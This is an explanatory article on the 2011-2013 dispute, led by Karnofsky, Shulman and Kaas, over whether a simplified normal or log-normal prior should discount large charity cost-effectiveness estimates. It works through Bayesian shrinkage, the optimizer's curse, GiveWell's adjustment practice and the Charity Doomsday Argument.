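# Keeping a simplified prior that conflicts with known possibilities when no better model is available

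## What was the disagreement about?

In August 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published an argument against acting on rough calculations of how much good a donation will do. He argued that a donor who reads that some cause does a thousand times the usual good per dollar should mostly disbelieve it, because very few actions do that much good and rough calculations often go wrong. He illustrated the argument with a simple probability model based on the bell curve. Critics replied that this model assigned almost no probability to things that had already happened, such as vaccination programmes that save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than ordinary giving, or to things that appear physically possible, such as a civilisation spread over many stars. Karnofsky granted that the model failed in places but kept it, arguing that nobody had offered a better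 one with different broad conclusions. The dispute was therefore partly about charity and partly about what to do with a model that has known faults when nothing better is available.

### The probability involved

Karnofsky gives the example of choosing between two restaurants. A new one has 3 online reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Ranking them by average rating would put the new one first, which seems wrong.

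Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that one restaurant in ten is excellent and the rest are ordinary, and that an excellent restaurant gets five stars from 80 percent of its reviewers and an ordinary one from 50 percent. Before anyone looks at the reviews, the new restaurant has a one-in-ten chance of being excellent. This is the *prior*, the probability given to each possible value of a quantity before a particular piece of evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is how probable the evidence would be for each possible true value. Three five-star reviews out of three have a probability of about 51 percent at an excellent restaurant and 12.5 percent at an ordinary one, so they favour excellence by roughly four to one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio, which gives the *posterior*: odds of about 4 to 9, or a 31 percent chance that the restaurant is excellent. It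 is still probably ordinary. Now suppose that the older restaurant's 200 reviewers judged independently and 160 of them gave it five stars. Their reviews favour excellence by more than ten thousand trillion to one, so the prior hardly matters.

*Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a blog post that appeared on the same day as Karnofsky's, called the result important and intuitive, since three reviews are too few to move anyone far from the expectation that a restaurant is average. Karnofsky took his working version from BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as though each had started with ten reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. By that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70. He noted that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten rather than one or a hundred, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. BeerAdvocate at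 least knows the average score of a beer, whereas nobody knows the average good done by a charitable dollar, or even which charities to include in the average.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives. A very unlikely result can dominate the sum if it is large enough, so the expected value depends heavily on how quickly probability falls in the *tails* of the distribution, where the most extreme results lie.

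A *normal* distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a thin tail, one that falls off faster than exponentially. About one draw in 32,000 lies more than four standard deviations (a measure of the curve's width) above the middle, and draws more than eight above it are some 50 billion times rarer still. A *log-normal* distribution is a bell curve over the logarithm of a quantity, so equal steps along the curve multiply the quantity by equal factors instead of adding equal amounts. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the same one-in-32,000 draw is more than 10,000 times the median. In a *power law*, the probability of exceeding a value X is proportional to X raised to the power of minus α, where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1, doubling X halves the probability, however large X already is. Power laws have heavy tails, and the log-normal's tail is heavier than the normal's but lighter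 than any power law's.

### From the first post to the 2013 reply

The disagreement grew out of a smaller one about the charity Deworm the World. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes giving to effective charities, defended the charity with a published estimate of $3.40 for each disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life gained. He assumed for the sake of argument that the 26 percent of spending outside its main programmes achieved nothing. This raised the cost only to $4.60, which still looked excellent. Karnofsky thought Crouch was being cautious about the wrong thing, because he had not adjusted the $3.40 estimate itself.

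In GiveWell's *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, dated 18 August 2011, he used the name "explicit expected value" for the method of calculating an estimate and acting on it as it stands, however shaky it is. In one of his examples, a person can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. A person following the explicit method would fund the research and let the child drown. He had also met people who held that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones, because so much is at stake that any imaginable probability of success would be high enough. The most extreme case is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens, without evidence, to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. However small the chance that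 the threat is real, the stranger can always name a number big enough to make paying look worthwhile.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at Karnofsky's request. If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, the posterior mean falls between the prior mean and the estimate, closer to whichever is more precise. Amodei kept this analysis separate from his own opinions on giving. Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the framework and would probably keep objecting to the explicit method even if the framework turned out to be flawed.

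Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, objected early on to a chart with a prior centred on 0 and an estimate centred on 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves barely overlap. Yudkowsky wrote that someone in that position should suspect one of his assumptions rather than multiply the curves and report the answer. Another commenter took the charts as artificial examples meant only to make the adjustment visible. That is partly fair, but Karnofsky himself describes a Pascal's mugging as a claim wildly outside the prior, so the chart shows the kind of case he most wanted the model to handle.

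In the comments on GiveWell's blog in 2011, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, began by agreeing with the post. He gave the example that if someone scores 150 on an IQ test, one should expect a lower score on a second test, because the population average is 100. Karnofsky replied that Ord did not seem to accept the substance of the post, given how readily Giving What We Can quoted raw estimates. Ord then said he disagreed about the normal and log-normal distributions, which he thought were wrong for cases like the mugging. Strictly speaking, he said, the log-normal was wrong even for health programmes in poor countries, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost, but he still thought it a useful approximation there.

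In the same thread, a reader named David Barry calculated how much the width of a prior affects the result. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it came from the top 5 percent of a log-normal range. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but for $260 if they span only a factor of ten. Barry thought that the two organisations disagreed mainly about this width, and he was discussing ordinary health charities rather than extreme cases.

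GiveWell published Karnofsky's second post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, on 10 November 2011. It added the assumption that the error in a back-of-the-envelope estimate grows in proportion to the estimate. Under that assumption, beyond a certain point, a higher estimate should *lower* one's opinion of a charity. Karnofsky offered the model to illustrate his views, not to justify them, and wrote that the normal distribution was not crucial to it.

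Carl Shulman, who wrote often on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential), objected the same day. In comments on GiveWell's blog (2011), he argued that a normal prior would rule out successes already on record. He also argued that both the normal and the log-normal would let someone conclude, without gathering evidence, that humanity has no great future, which he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". Karnofsky conceded that a literal normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, but he called a log-normal one "quite defensible" and expected the analysis to broadly hold even for a power law. On 13 November, Ord argued that the log-normal's upper tail was also too thin, citing smallpox and the Green Revolution.

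In the same thread, a reader named Ron Noble commented on 23 December that the assumption about error was extremely unrealistic. Karnofsky replied that his model did depart from reality in some ways, but that pointing this out was not, by itself, much of an objection. "All models are simplifications," he wrote, and all of them break down somewhere. The important question, he said, was "whether there is a better model that leads to different big-picture implications". He added that "no one has yet proposed such a model" and that his intuition was that none exists. He had made a milder claim in another comment on the second post, saying that he knew of no equally sophisticated model that contradicted his broad conclusions and that further sophistication would probably leave them in place.

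He did say what kind of prior would damage his conclusions. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold under any reasonable prior where it does, and he expected any prior where it doesn't to have strange implications of its own. He said he had not proved this and did not know it to be true.

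The fullest answer, Steven Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, didn't appear until March 2013. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the new name of Yudkowsky's organisation, funded the paper. MIRI raised money for work on existential risk, so it had a stake in the answer. Asked about his instructions, Kaas said that the project was first described to him as a response drawing out the counterintuitive implications of Karnofsky's approach, or else as whatever synthesis of the comments he thought accurate. His supervisor confirmed this. Karnofsky, Shulman and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had taken part in the 2011 thread, gave feedback on the text. The funding is a reason to look closely at which considerations Kaas chose to stress, but it doesn't affect whether his arithmetic is right, which any reader can check.

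Kaas made three claims. First, adjusting an estimate towards a prior may count the prior twice, if whoever made the estimate had already allowed for it. Second, Karnofsky's models make existential-risk work a bad bet only if the prior treats enormous returns as almost impossible. Third, nobody has the knowledge to justify such a prior. Kaas thought the first claim inessential and the third the core of the controversy. He quoted the "no better model" passage and rejected it, arguing that any prior strong enough to cancel the value of a vast future must have the same fault as the simplified curve.

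### What nobody disputed

The disagreement was about how to calculate expected value, not whether to maximise it. Karnofsky described himself as risk-neutral in his giving and wanted to do the most expected good, but he objected that the explicit method calculates expected value badly. Ord thought the first post perhaps conflated the goal with the way of calculating it. Two other commenters suggested that the post should have made its position clear at the beginning, and Kaas opened his discussion of the method by warning readers not to mistake this for a dispute about the goal.

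All of them also accepted that a shaky estimate should move towards the prior. GiveWell still applies that principle, though less formally. GiveWell explains in its much later *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* that it mostly guards against inflated estimates by sceptically adjusting the key inputs.

Karnofsky also did not claim that priors rule out work on existential risk. Replying to Kaas in 2013, he wrote that he agreed with the title of the post and always had. In his view, the adjustment defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong case for its own effectiveness. Yudkowsky had taken a similar position in 2011, when he told his colleagues to drop arguments based on a small probability of a large impact, but he did not think the probability was small in the case of AI. Beckstead pointed out under Kaas's post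 that GiveWell had come to treat reducing global catastrophic risks as a priority for its newer research arm. The post's title therefore denies something Karnofsky had not asserted, although a reader of the 2011 posts could easily have thought he had.

### Where they parted

With all that agreed, three questions remain, and the participants often argued about them as if they were one.

Whether the prior is wrong in the tails is a question of fact, and evidence about past charities and about physics bears on it directly. Karnofsky gave up the literal normal curve within days, but he kept the log-normal while acknowledging that there were arguments against it.

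One point of disagreement was whether the prior's error mattered to the decision. A prior can be absurd about extreme cases and still be sound for choosing between mosquito nets and deworming pills, because the extremes don't affect that choice. In November 2011, Beckstead found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for charities that deliver health care directly in poor countries, but implausible for charity in general. He doubted that it could show existential-risk work to be the worse investment. Karnofsky replied that, in his experience, rough calculations could have assigned enormous value to a great many actions, few of which had worked out.

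Karnofsky and Shulman disagreed about whether critics of a prior must supply an alternative. Karnofsky asked his critics for a specific prior that leads to different conclusions. Shulman thought that refuting the existing one was enough. He argued that if a model puts the chance of an event below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the event then happens repeatedly, the model is broken, and the next step is to find out how it could be so wrong. Kaas partly met Karnofsky's request by sketching what other priors would imply, though he called this only an initial stab. Karnofsky's wording in his reply to Noble also left open that he could change his mind without a rival model, if arguments against the conclusions themselves were strong enough to make him seriously reconsider.

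## How does the simplified prior turn a large estimate into a small one?

Karnofsky measured the good done by a donation in standard deviations of his prior. On this scale, 0 is the average charity and 1 is a charity better than about 84 percent of the rest. An estimate of 10 puts a charity ten standard deviations above average. How much of that difference a donor should believe depends on the *estimate error*, the spread of such estimates around the truth.

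### Averaging the prior and the estimate

Let v be the true value, m the prior mean and s the prior's standard deviation. Let x be the estimate and e the standard deviation of its error. If the prior and the error are both normal, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves:

posterior(v) ∝ exp(−(v − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²)

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and two quadratics in v add up to another quadratic, so the posterior is also a bell curve. Its mean lies at its peak, where the slopes of the two exponents cancel:

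(v − m)/s² = (x − v)/e²

Solving for v gives

posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the standard deviation squared). If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate x with standard deviation e shrinks to x/(1 + e²).

In the charts in Karnofsky's first post on GiveWell's blog, the estimate stays at 10 while its error varies. With an error of 0.5, the estimate gets four times the weight of the prior, and the posterior mean is 8. With an error of 1, the weights are equal and the posterior mean is 5. With an error of 10, the prior gets a hundred times the weight of the estimate, and the posterior mean falls to about 0.1.

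The posterior's standard deviation depends on the prior's standard deviation s and the estimate's error e, but not on the estimate x. When s and e are both 1, it is 0.71 whether the estimate is 1 or 10. For an estimate of 10, the formula gives 5, with less uncertainty than either the prior or the estimate had, although 5 is five standard deviations from both the prior's mean and the estimate. Yudkowsky objected that the formula doesn't account for this conflict between the two.

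If the error stays the same size, a higher estimate always produces a higher posterior mean. Even with an error of 10, an estimate of one million gives a posterior mean of about 9,900. A bell-shaped prior alone therefore can't reduce an extravagant estimate to a small one.

### Letting the error grow with the claim

Karnofsky got the stronger result by assuming that a very rough estimate of X "could easily be 0 or 2X", so that its error has a standard deviation of X. Putting e = X into the formula gives a posterior mean of X/(X² + 1), or 1/(X + 1/X). The denominator is smallest when X is 1, so the posterior mean peaks there, at 0.5. It falls to 0.4 for an estimate of 2, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10, and about 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. Doubling an already large estimate cuts its weight to about a quarter, so the posterior mean roughly halves.

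This was Karnofsky's answer to Pascal's mugging. When he reposted the essay from GiveWell's blog on the forum LessWrong, he said that as far as he knew, nobody had proposed this solution before. Suppose the stranger's threat is a claim of one million on Karnofsky's scale. Someone using the explicit method might allow a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless and still value it at 100. On the falling curve, the same claim is worth about one millionth, and a larger claim is worth even less. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred. He also objected to multiplying a suspicious estimate by 10 or 20 percent and adjusting no further, because a fixed discount doesn't depend on how far the estimate is from the prior.

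The result depends heavily on how fast the error grows with the estimate, X. In the comments on the second post, Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as X and suggested X/2 or √X. Karnofsky replied that his conclusion holds for any fixed proportion, and he had already published a spreadsheet using X/2. His conclusion does hold for X/2, where the posterior mean peaks at X = 2 and then falls. With an error of √X, the posterior mean is X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1. The mugging still fails, because no claim can be worth more than one standard deviation of the prior, but a larger claim no longer counts for less than a smaller one. If the error grows any more slowly than √X, the posterior mean rises without limit and the mugging works again.

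Karnofsky defended proportional error by saying that a rough estimate should have about the same chance of being entirely wrong however large it is. He wrote on GiveWell's blog that if he had calculated that mosquito nets save lives for $0.0001 each, he would have suspected a mistake straight away. Noble pointed out that, with proportional error, the better a charity looks, the more disastrous it might be. Taken alone, an estimate of 1,000 with a normal error of 1,000 leaves about a 2 percent chance that the charity is at least 1,000 standard deviations *worse* than average. Karnofsky answered that this doesn't happen if the calculation uses logarithms. He accepted that strict proportionality makes estimates close to zero absurdly precise, but considered this irrelevant to the large claims he cared about.

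There is a better reason to expect a falling curve, one that doesn't assume in advance that large estimates have large errors. Suppose that nine estimates in ten have an error of 1, that the tenth comes from a botched calculation with an error of 100, and that the donor can't tell which is which. With Karnofsky's prior, an estimate of 4 has a posterior mean of about 1.8, an estimate of 6 about 0.2, and an estimate of 10 about 0.001. A sound calculation would hardly ever produce a 6, so a 6 probably came from a botched one. This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for, since the extreme result is itself a reason to doubt the method behind it. The effect requires a prior under which true values of 6 are very rare. It also isn't a complete defence against the mugger, because the botched calculations here have a fixed error, so a claim of ten million would still have a posterior mean of about 1,000.

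Researchers who study business success have found a similar pattern. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which exceptional success tends to come from settings where early luck makes later success more likely. Luck can outweigh merit in these settings, so the most successful people may be less able than moderately successful people.

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) restated his answer to the mugging. He wanted a rule under which he would gladly pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, for an astronomically large N, but would refuse to pay $1 to a stranger in the street who promised to save them. He treated the explicit calculation and the prior as two models of the same action and again weighted each by the inverse of its variance. A calculation so uncertain that it covers an enormous range almost evenly therefore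 has hardly any effect, so nobody has to assign the stranger's story a minute probability. According to a note added a month later, the analysis works with medians because the very heavy-tailed distributions it uses have unrealistically high means. This is a serious gap, since an expected value is a mean. Karnofsky maintained that the same qualitative points hold for means, but he had not constructed a distribution with a plausible mean to show this.

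### Why separate lines of evidence matter

Suppose n people estimate the same charity independently, each with an error of X, and all arrive at X. Averaging their results cuts the error to X/√n, and the posterior mean becomes nX/(X² + n). Its peak moves to X = √n and rises to √n/2.

| Estimate (X) | One estimate | Four independent estimates | A hundred independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
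| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

When the claim X is much larger than √n, where n is the number of estimates, the posterior mean is close to n/X, so it doubles if the number of estimates doubles and halves if the claim doubles. When X is much smaller than √n, the posterior mean is close to X. Karnofsky concluded that someone with poor information should work on improving it, and that comparing the sizes of estimates becomes worthwhile only once the information is good. He used this to defend GiveWell's practice at the time of requiring charities to pass a cost-effectiveness threshold without ranking them much beyond it.

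Karnofsky preferred to look for places where a charity's account of itself could turn out false, which he compared to investigative journalism, rather than have GiveWell commission many more cost-effectiveness estimates. Such estimates tend to share background data and make the same simplifications, so their errors are correlated. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than two independent ones.

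The assumption that all the estimates agree is odd, though. Ten independent estimates with errors as large as X would scatter widely, and some would probably be negative. If all ten came out at X, a donor would have good reason to think that the errors were much smaller than X or that the estimates weren't independent.

### Picking the best of many estimates

Some scepticism is justified even without a bell-shaped prior. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. Since that option's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate must on average be at least as high as the best option's true value. The chosen option can't be worth more than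 the best one, and it will sometimes be worth less.

When three options are equally good and the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate overshoots by 0.85 on average. With thirty options the overshoot is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The overshoot is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler first reported an average of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. They raised this to 0.54 in a *Correction to* their paper (2007), after a reader alerted them to a fault in their simulation. In this case, the best option still has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time.

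The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the person choosing isn't necessarily making a bad decision. The mistake is to expect the chosen option to perform as well as estimated. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share the same prior, the Bayesian adjustment shrinks them by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

Unequal errors do lead to bad choices. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with an estimate error of 50, and half were "speculative", with an error of 200. The charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93 percent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. On average, funding the top grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top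 speculative one.

Smith and Winkler propose ranking options by their posterior means. For normal curves, their formula is the same weighted average that Karnofsky used. In titotal's simulation, this formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2. After that correction, the top-ranked charity was grounded about 90 percent of the time, and the choice between the two types was right about 75 percent of the time. But titotal knew the true spread of effects because he had chosen it. A real evaluator sees only estimates, which mix real differences with errors, and has to guess how much of the variation comes from each.

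So the optimizer's curse supports moving high estimates down, and moving the noisier ones further, but how far still depends on the prior. A commenter on the forum post *How much do you believe your results* objected that heavy discounts require errors about as large as the real differences between options. If the best charity really is ten standard deviations above average, errors of ordinary size hardly affect its lead. The curse also doesn't imply that a larger claim should count for less than a smaller one. Karnofsky needed his assumption about growing error, or something like the botched calculations described above, to reach that conclusion.

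### Discounting the same estimate twice

An estimate may already contain a prior. Suppose an analyst starts with a raw figure of 10 and an error of 1, applies Karnofsky's prior, and reports 5 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A reader who takes that 5 for a raw figure and applies the same prior again gets 3.3. The second adjustment uses no new information and counts the prior twice, which was Kaas's complaint in 2013.

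Whether the complaint applies depends on what the reported number represents. The measured effect in a single clinical trial is raw data, so a reader should adjust it. An expert's considered answer to "how much good will this do?" should already reflect that most projects disappoint, so a reader who shares the expert's prior should not adjust it further. A reader with a different prior would have to remove the expert's before applying their own, and experts rarely state their priors precisely enough for that.

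Most rough calculations fall in between. In his deworming estimate, for instance, Crouch lowered one input and left the others unadjusted. Karnofsky thought proper adjustments were very rare in such calculations, so he considered double counting a small danger compared with not adjusting at all. His view is reasonable for the examples he chose, but less convincing for a forecast whose author has spent months looking for reasons it might be too high.

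Choosing the highest estimate can also bring overestimation back. If one analyst ranks many charities by posterior means, using an accurate prior, the top charity should on average do as well as predicted. But if a donor collects estimates from many analysts, each promoting a different cause, the highest may come from the analyst with the most generous prior. The donor is then justified in discounting that estimate further, even though every analyst has already applied a discount.

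### How GiveWell adjusts its estimates

GiveWell has had to deal with double counting. Noah Haber, one of the winners of a contest GiveWell held for criticism of its work, argued that GiveWell was exposed to the optimizer's curse because it didn't model its uncertainty explicitly. Haber recommended calculating a range of possible values for each programme and ranking programmes by a low point in the range, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell declined in its December 2023 plan, saying that its inputs mostly reflected its considered beliefs already, so a further penalty for uncertainty would push the results below what it believed.

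The adjustments to those inputs can be large. One long-running study found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10 percent. GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect, because nobody had replicated the result and because the children's schooling and other intermediate outcomes had improved too little to explain it. GiveWell accepts the measured effect of seasonal malaria medicine with little or no adjustment, since several well-conducted trials support it. Its staff compare each input with other evidence and judge what seems plausible, rather than writing down a prior distribution and applying Bayes' rule. They judge the inputs individually because they find it easier to assess an effect on income than a final cost-effectiveness figure.

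GiveWell also described places where it had failed to do this. To estimate how much insecticide resistance reduces the effectiveness of mosquito nets, it had averaged laboratory tests separately for each country, although results within a country often ranged from 0 to 100 percent. This produced a 59 percent reduction for Chad and 14 percent for neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell thought the gap was mostly noise and planned to correct the figures, perhaps by moving each country's figure towards a regional average.

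GiveWell accepted part of the criticism and planned to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for its main inputs. For some programmes it would also run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw each input at random from its range and recalculate the result. An illustrative model of a net campaign in Uganda put its value at 18 times that of giving people cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 times and a 75th percentile of 27 times. GiveWell would still rank programmes mainly by the best guess, while also weighing expert opinion and each organisation's record. A simulation varies only the inputs already in the model, so it can't reveal an important benefit or cost that the model leaves out.

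In titotal's view, adding a correction for the optimizer's curse on top of the deworming discount would be a mistake, since the discount already allows for a lucky trial. But GiveWell's defence didn't fully persuade him. If two programmes receive the same scrutiny and one remains far more uncertain, GiveWell appears to treat its best guesses for both as equally reliable, which could still favour the uncertain one. No further correction is needed if the staff's judgements have already lowered the uncertain programme's estimate enough. GiveWell says it can't check whether they have, because it almost never observes the true values.

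## What known facts does the prior conflict with?

A donor can roughly check a prior, even without knowing a charity's true value, by asking how improbable it makes things that have already happened or that physics seems to allow. Shulman made both checks in two comments on GiveWell's blog in November 2011.

### Programmes that have already worked

Shulman's first example was evidence from experiments and government statistics that vaccinating people in poor countries saved lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities trying to save lives in rich ones. A normal prior assigns almost no probability to such a gap. By his figures, only one charity in tens of thousands would be more than four standard deviations above the median, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven.

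Seven standard deviations is far too few for a gap of that size. On a normal curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the average charity achieves nothing, a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile is 128 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of a charity at least that good is below 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰. If the average charity does some good, the distance is greater still. A wider curve doesn't bring the distance below 128 standard deviations, because the 90th percentile moves outwards in proportion.

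However good the evidence for a vaccine, someone who really held this prior would have to believe that a hoax or a systematic error was the likelier explanation. Shulman thought such a person could not accept, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or funding Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution did much more good than typical charity. GiveWell's research would also have little point. A commenter on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* noted that the United States alone has more than a million organisations in the tax category that covers charities. If the good they do followed a normal curve centred on zero, the best of a million would typically be less than four times as good as one at the 90th percentile.

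The log-normal prior fits the past much better. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, a charity 100 times as good as the 90th percentile is 3.3 standard deviations out, and about one charity in 1,900 is at least that good. But the result depends on the prior's width as well as its shape. In Barry's narrower version, where the middle 95 percent of charities span only a factor of ten, the probability of a charity at least that good is about 10⁻²⁰. Barry's calculation is not at fault, because he meant that range for charities treating a single disease, but a donor who applied it to charity in general would bring back most of the problem. Ord's point on GiveWell's blog about programmes that pay for themselves is also evidence against the log-normal's upper tail, because a net cost near zero makes cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high.

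### When the prior and the estimate hardly overlap

A short calculation supports Yudkowsky's objection to the chart with an estimate of 10 and an error of 1. If the prior and the error are both right, estimates should scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. An estimate of 10 is then about seven standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of one that high is less than one in a trillion. A donor who sees one should conclude that the prior or the error is wrong, since either mistake is far more likely than such a coincidence.

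Kaas agreed, but noted that another of Karnofsky's charts makes more sense. If the estimate's error is 10, estimates scatter so widely that about one in six is 10 or higher, so an estimate of 10 is unsurprising. The model is then self-consistent, but its prior is as extreme as before. The height of the prior's curve at 10 is only e⁻⁵⁰ of its height at 0, or about 2 × 10⁻²², which Kaas thought might as well be zero. An estimate whose error equals its size raises the odds of its own value over zero by a factor of only 1.65, however large the estimate is. It would take a hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, to make a value of 10 as likely as a value of 0.

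Karnofsky had defended his sceptical prior by pointing to past disappointments. Kaas answered that a handful of failures is weak evidence when success was never likely. Suppose each calculation assumes a project has a 10 percent chance of visibly succeeding. Even if every calculation was sound, five such projects would all fail 59 percent of the time. It would take about 475 independent failures in a row to justify a factor as small as e⁻⁵⁰. The failures Karnofsky had in mind are a good reason to be sceptical, but nobody in the discussion listed nearly that many.

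### The Charity Doomsday Argument

Two days after his first comment, Shulman turned to the future with this argument:

1. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilisation, some charitable programmes are immensely cost-effective. Tracking dangerous asteroids is an example.
2. Under a normal or log-normal prior, it is overwhelmingly probable that no charity is immensely cost-effective.
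3. Therefore humanity is almost certain to die out early, stagnate or have a cramped future.

Shulman found the conclusion implausible and blamed the second premise. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the prior and avoid the conclusion has to reject the first premise, which combines several claims of different kinds.

One is the claim that a very large future is physically possible. Shulman referred to Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", Bostrom's term for the value lost if people use the resources of space late or never. A civilisation that captured much of the Sun's energy, or settled other stars, could support enormous populations. Kaas also reports a 2013 analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg of how many galaxies settlers from Earth could reach before the expansion of the universe carried those galaxies out of range. The settlers could reach 6.3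 billion galaxies at the speed of light, or 120 million at half that speed.

The first premise also assumes that money can reduce the risk of losing this future. The evidence for this is unusually good. Shulman said that a few million dollars a year over a couple of decades had paid for tracking 90 percent of asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Such an impact happens about once in a hundred million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. Kaas assumed that each one would cause human extinction and that smaller ones would kill nobody. On those assumptions, and with a world population of ten billion, removing the risk for a century would save about 10,000 existing lives on average and a millionth of the value of the future. The programme cost about $100 million, so each $10,000 saved one existing life and one ten-billionth of the future. The searchers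 found no large asteroid on course for Earth, and deflecting one would have cost more. But Kaas calculated that even a $100 trillion deflection would not change the expected cost by orders of magnitude, because it would so rarely be needed.

Nothing so far shows that the programme was better than ordinary aid. Kaas put the cost of saving a life through aid at $1,000, which makes aid ten times better than tracking if only people now alive count. The case for tracking depends on the ethical claim that future lives matter and that their value adds up. Tracking is better only if humanity's whole future is worth more than about ten times as much as everyone alive today. Kaas said that, as far as he knew, Karnofsky had never endorsed discounting the welfare of potential people. A commenter replied with a transcript and said it showed that Karnofsky found it very questionable to value creating a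 life at any reasonable fraction of the value of saving one. A donor who shares that view can reject the first premise while accepting all the physics.

The argument also needs a vast future to be not extremely improbable, since an expected value requires a probability and physics can at best show that such a future is possible. Suppose the future would contain 10²¹ lives. If it is certain to follow once the asteroid risk is gone, asteroid tracking is 10¹⁰ times as cost-effective as aid. If it has one chance in a million, tracking is still 10,000 times as cost-effective, and the two are equal at about one chance in ten billion. Beckstead wrote in the 2011 thread that he didn't see why anyone should be "absolutely shocked" if human actions had some very small effect on the risk of extinction. Neither he nor Shulman derived a probability. They argued that near-certainty in the other direction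 would need much stronger reasons than anyone had given, and an upper limit of one in ten billion is hard to defend from what was then known about spaceflight or the survival of civilisations.

### How far a log-normal prior helps

The severity of the log-normal's conflict with a large future depends on the width of the distribution and the size of that future. A world of ten billion people, each living for a century, would contain 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years. In the table, aid charities are the middle of the prior, which understates the conflict because most charities do less good than that. The table also uses the simplifying assumption that this future is certain to follow if no asteroid strikes.

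| Future | Lives | Value of tracking, relative to aid | Prior probability if one standard deviation is a factor of 10 | Prior probability if it is a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One such world | 10¹⁷ | 10⁶ | 1 in a billion | 1 in 740 |
| Ten thousand such worlds | 10²¹ | 10¹⁰ | about 10⁻²³ | 3 in 10 million |
| One in each of 6.3 billion galaxies | 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

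Shulman's second premise is about all charities, not one drawn at random. With a million charities and the narrower prior, the chance that any of them is 10¹⁰ times better than aid is about 10⁻¹⁷, so the premise holds. With the wider prior, the chance is about one in four, and the Charity Doomsday Argument fails for that future.

But the wider prior is much wider than any proposed in the 2011 discussions. Under it, the middle 95 percent of charities would span a factor of about 70 million, compared with 10,000 in Barry's reconstruction of GiveWell's view. Even the wider prior gives little probability to values like the one in the third row, though power-law priors give them much more.

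Shulman also imagined people living to see spacecraft settle the galaxy, with blueprints, radio messages and travellers arriving from other stars. He thought anyone who really held a normal or log-normal prior would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that a conspiracy was faking the evidence. He added that such evidence could surely convince both him and Karnofsky, so the prior didn't describe what either of them believed.

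He was right for the narrower log-normal. Suppose a person assigns a probability of one in a billion to having a delusion that would look exactly like a settled galaxy. If the prior probability of a real settled galaxy is 10⁻²³, the delusion is still 10¹⁴ times as likely. If the prior probability is 3 in 10 million, a real settled galaxy is about 300 times as likely as the delusion.

### The magic coin

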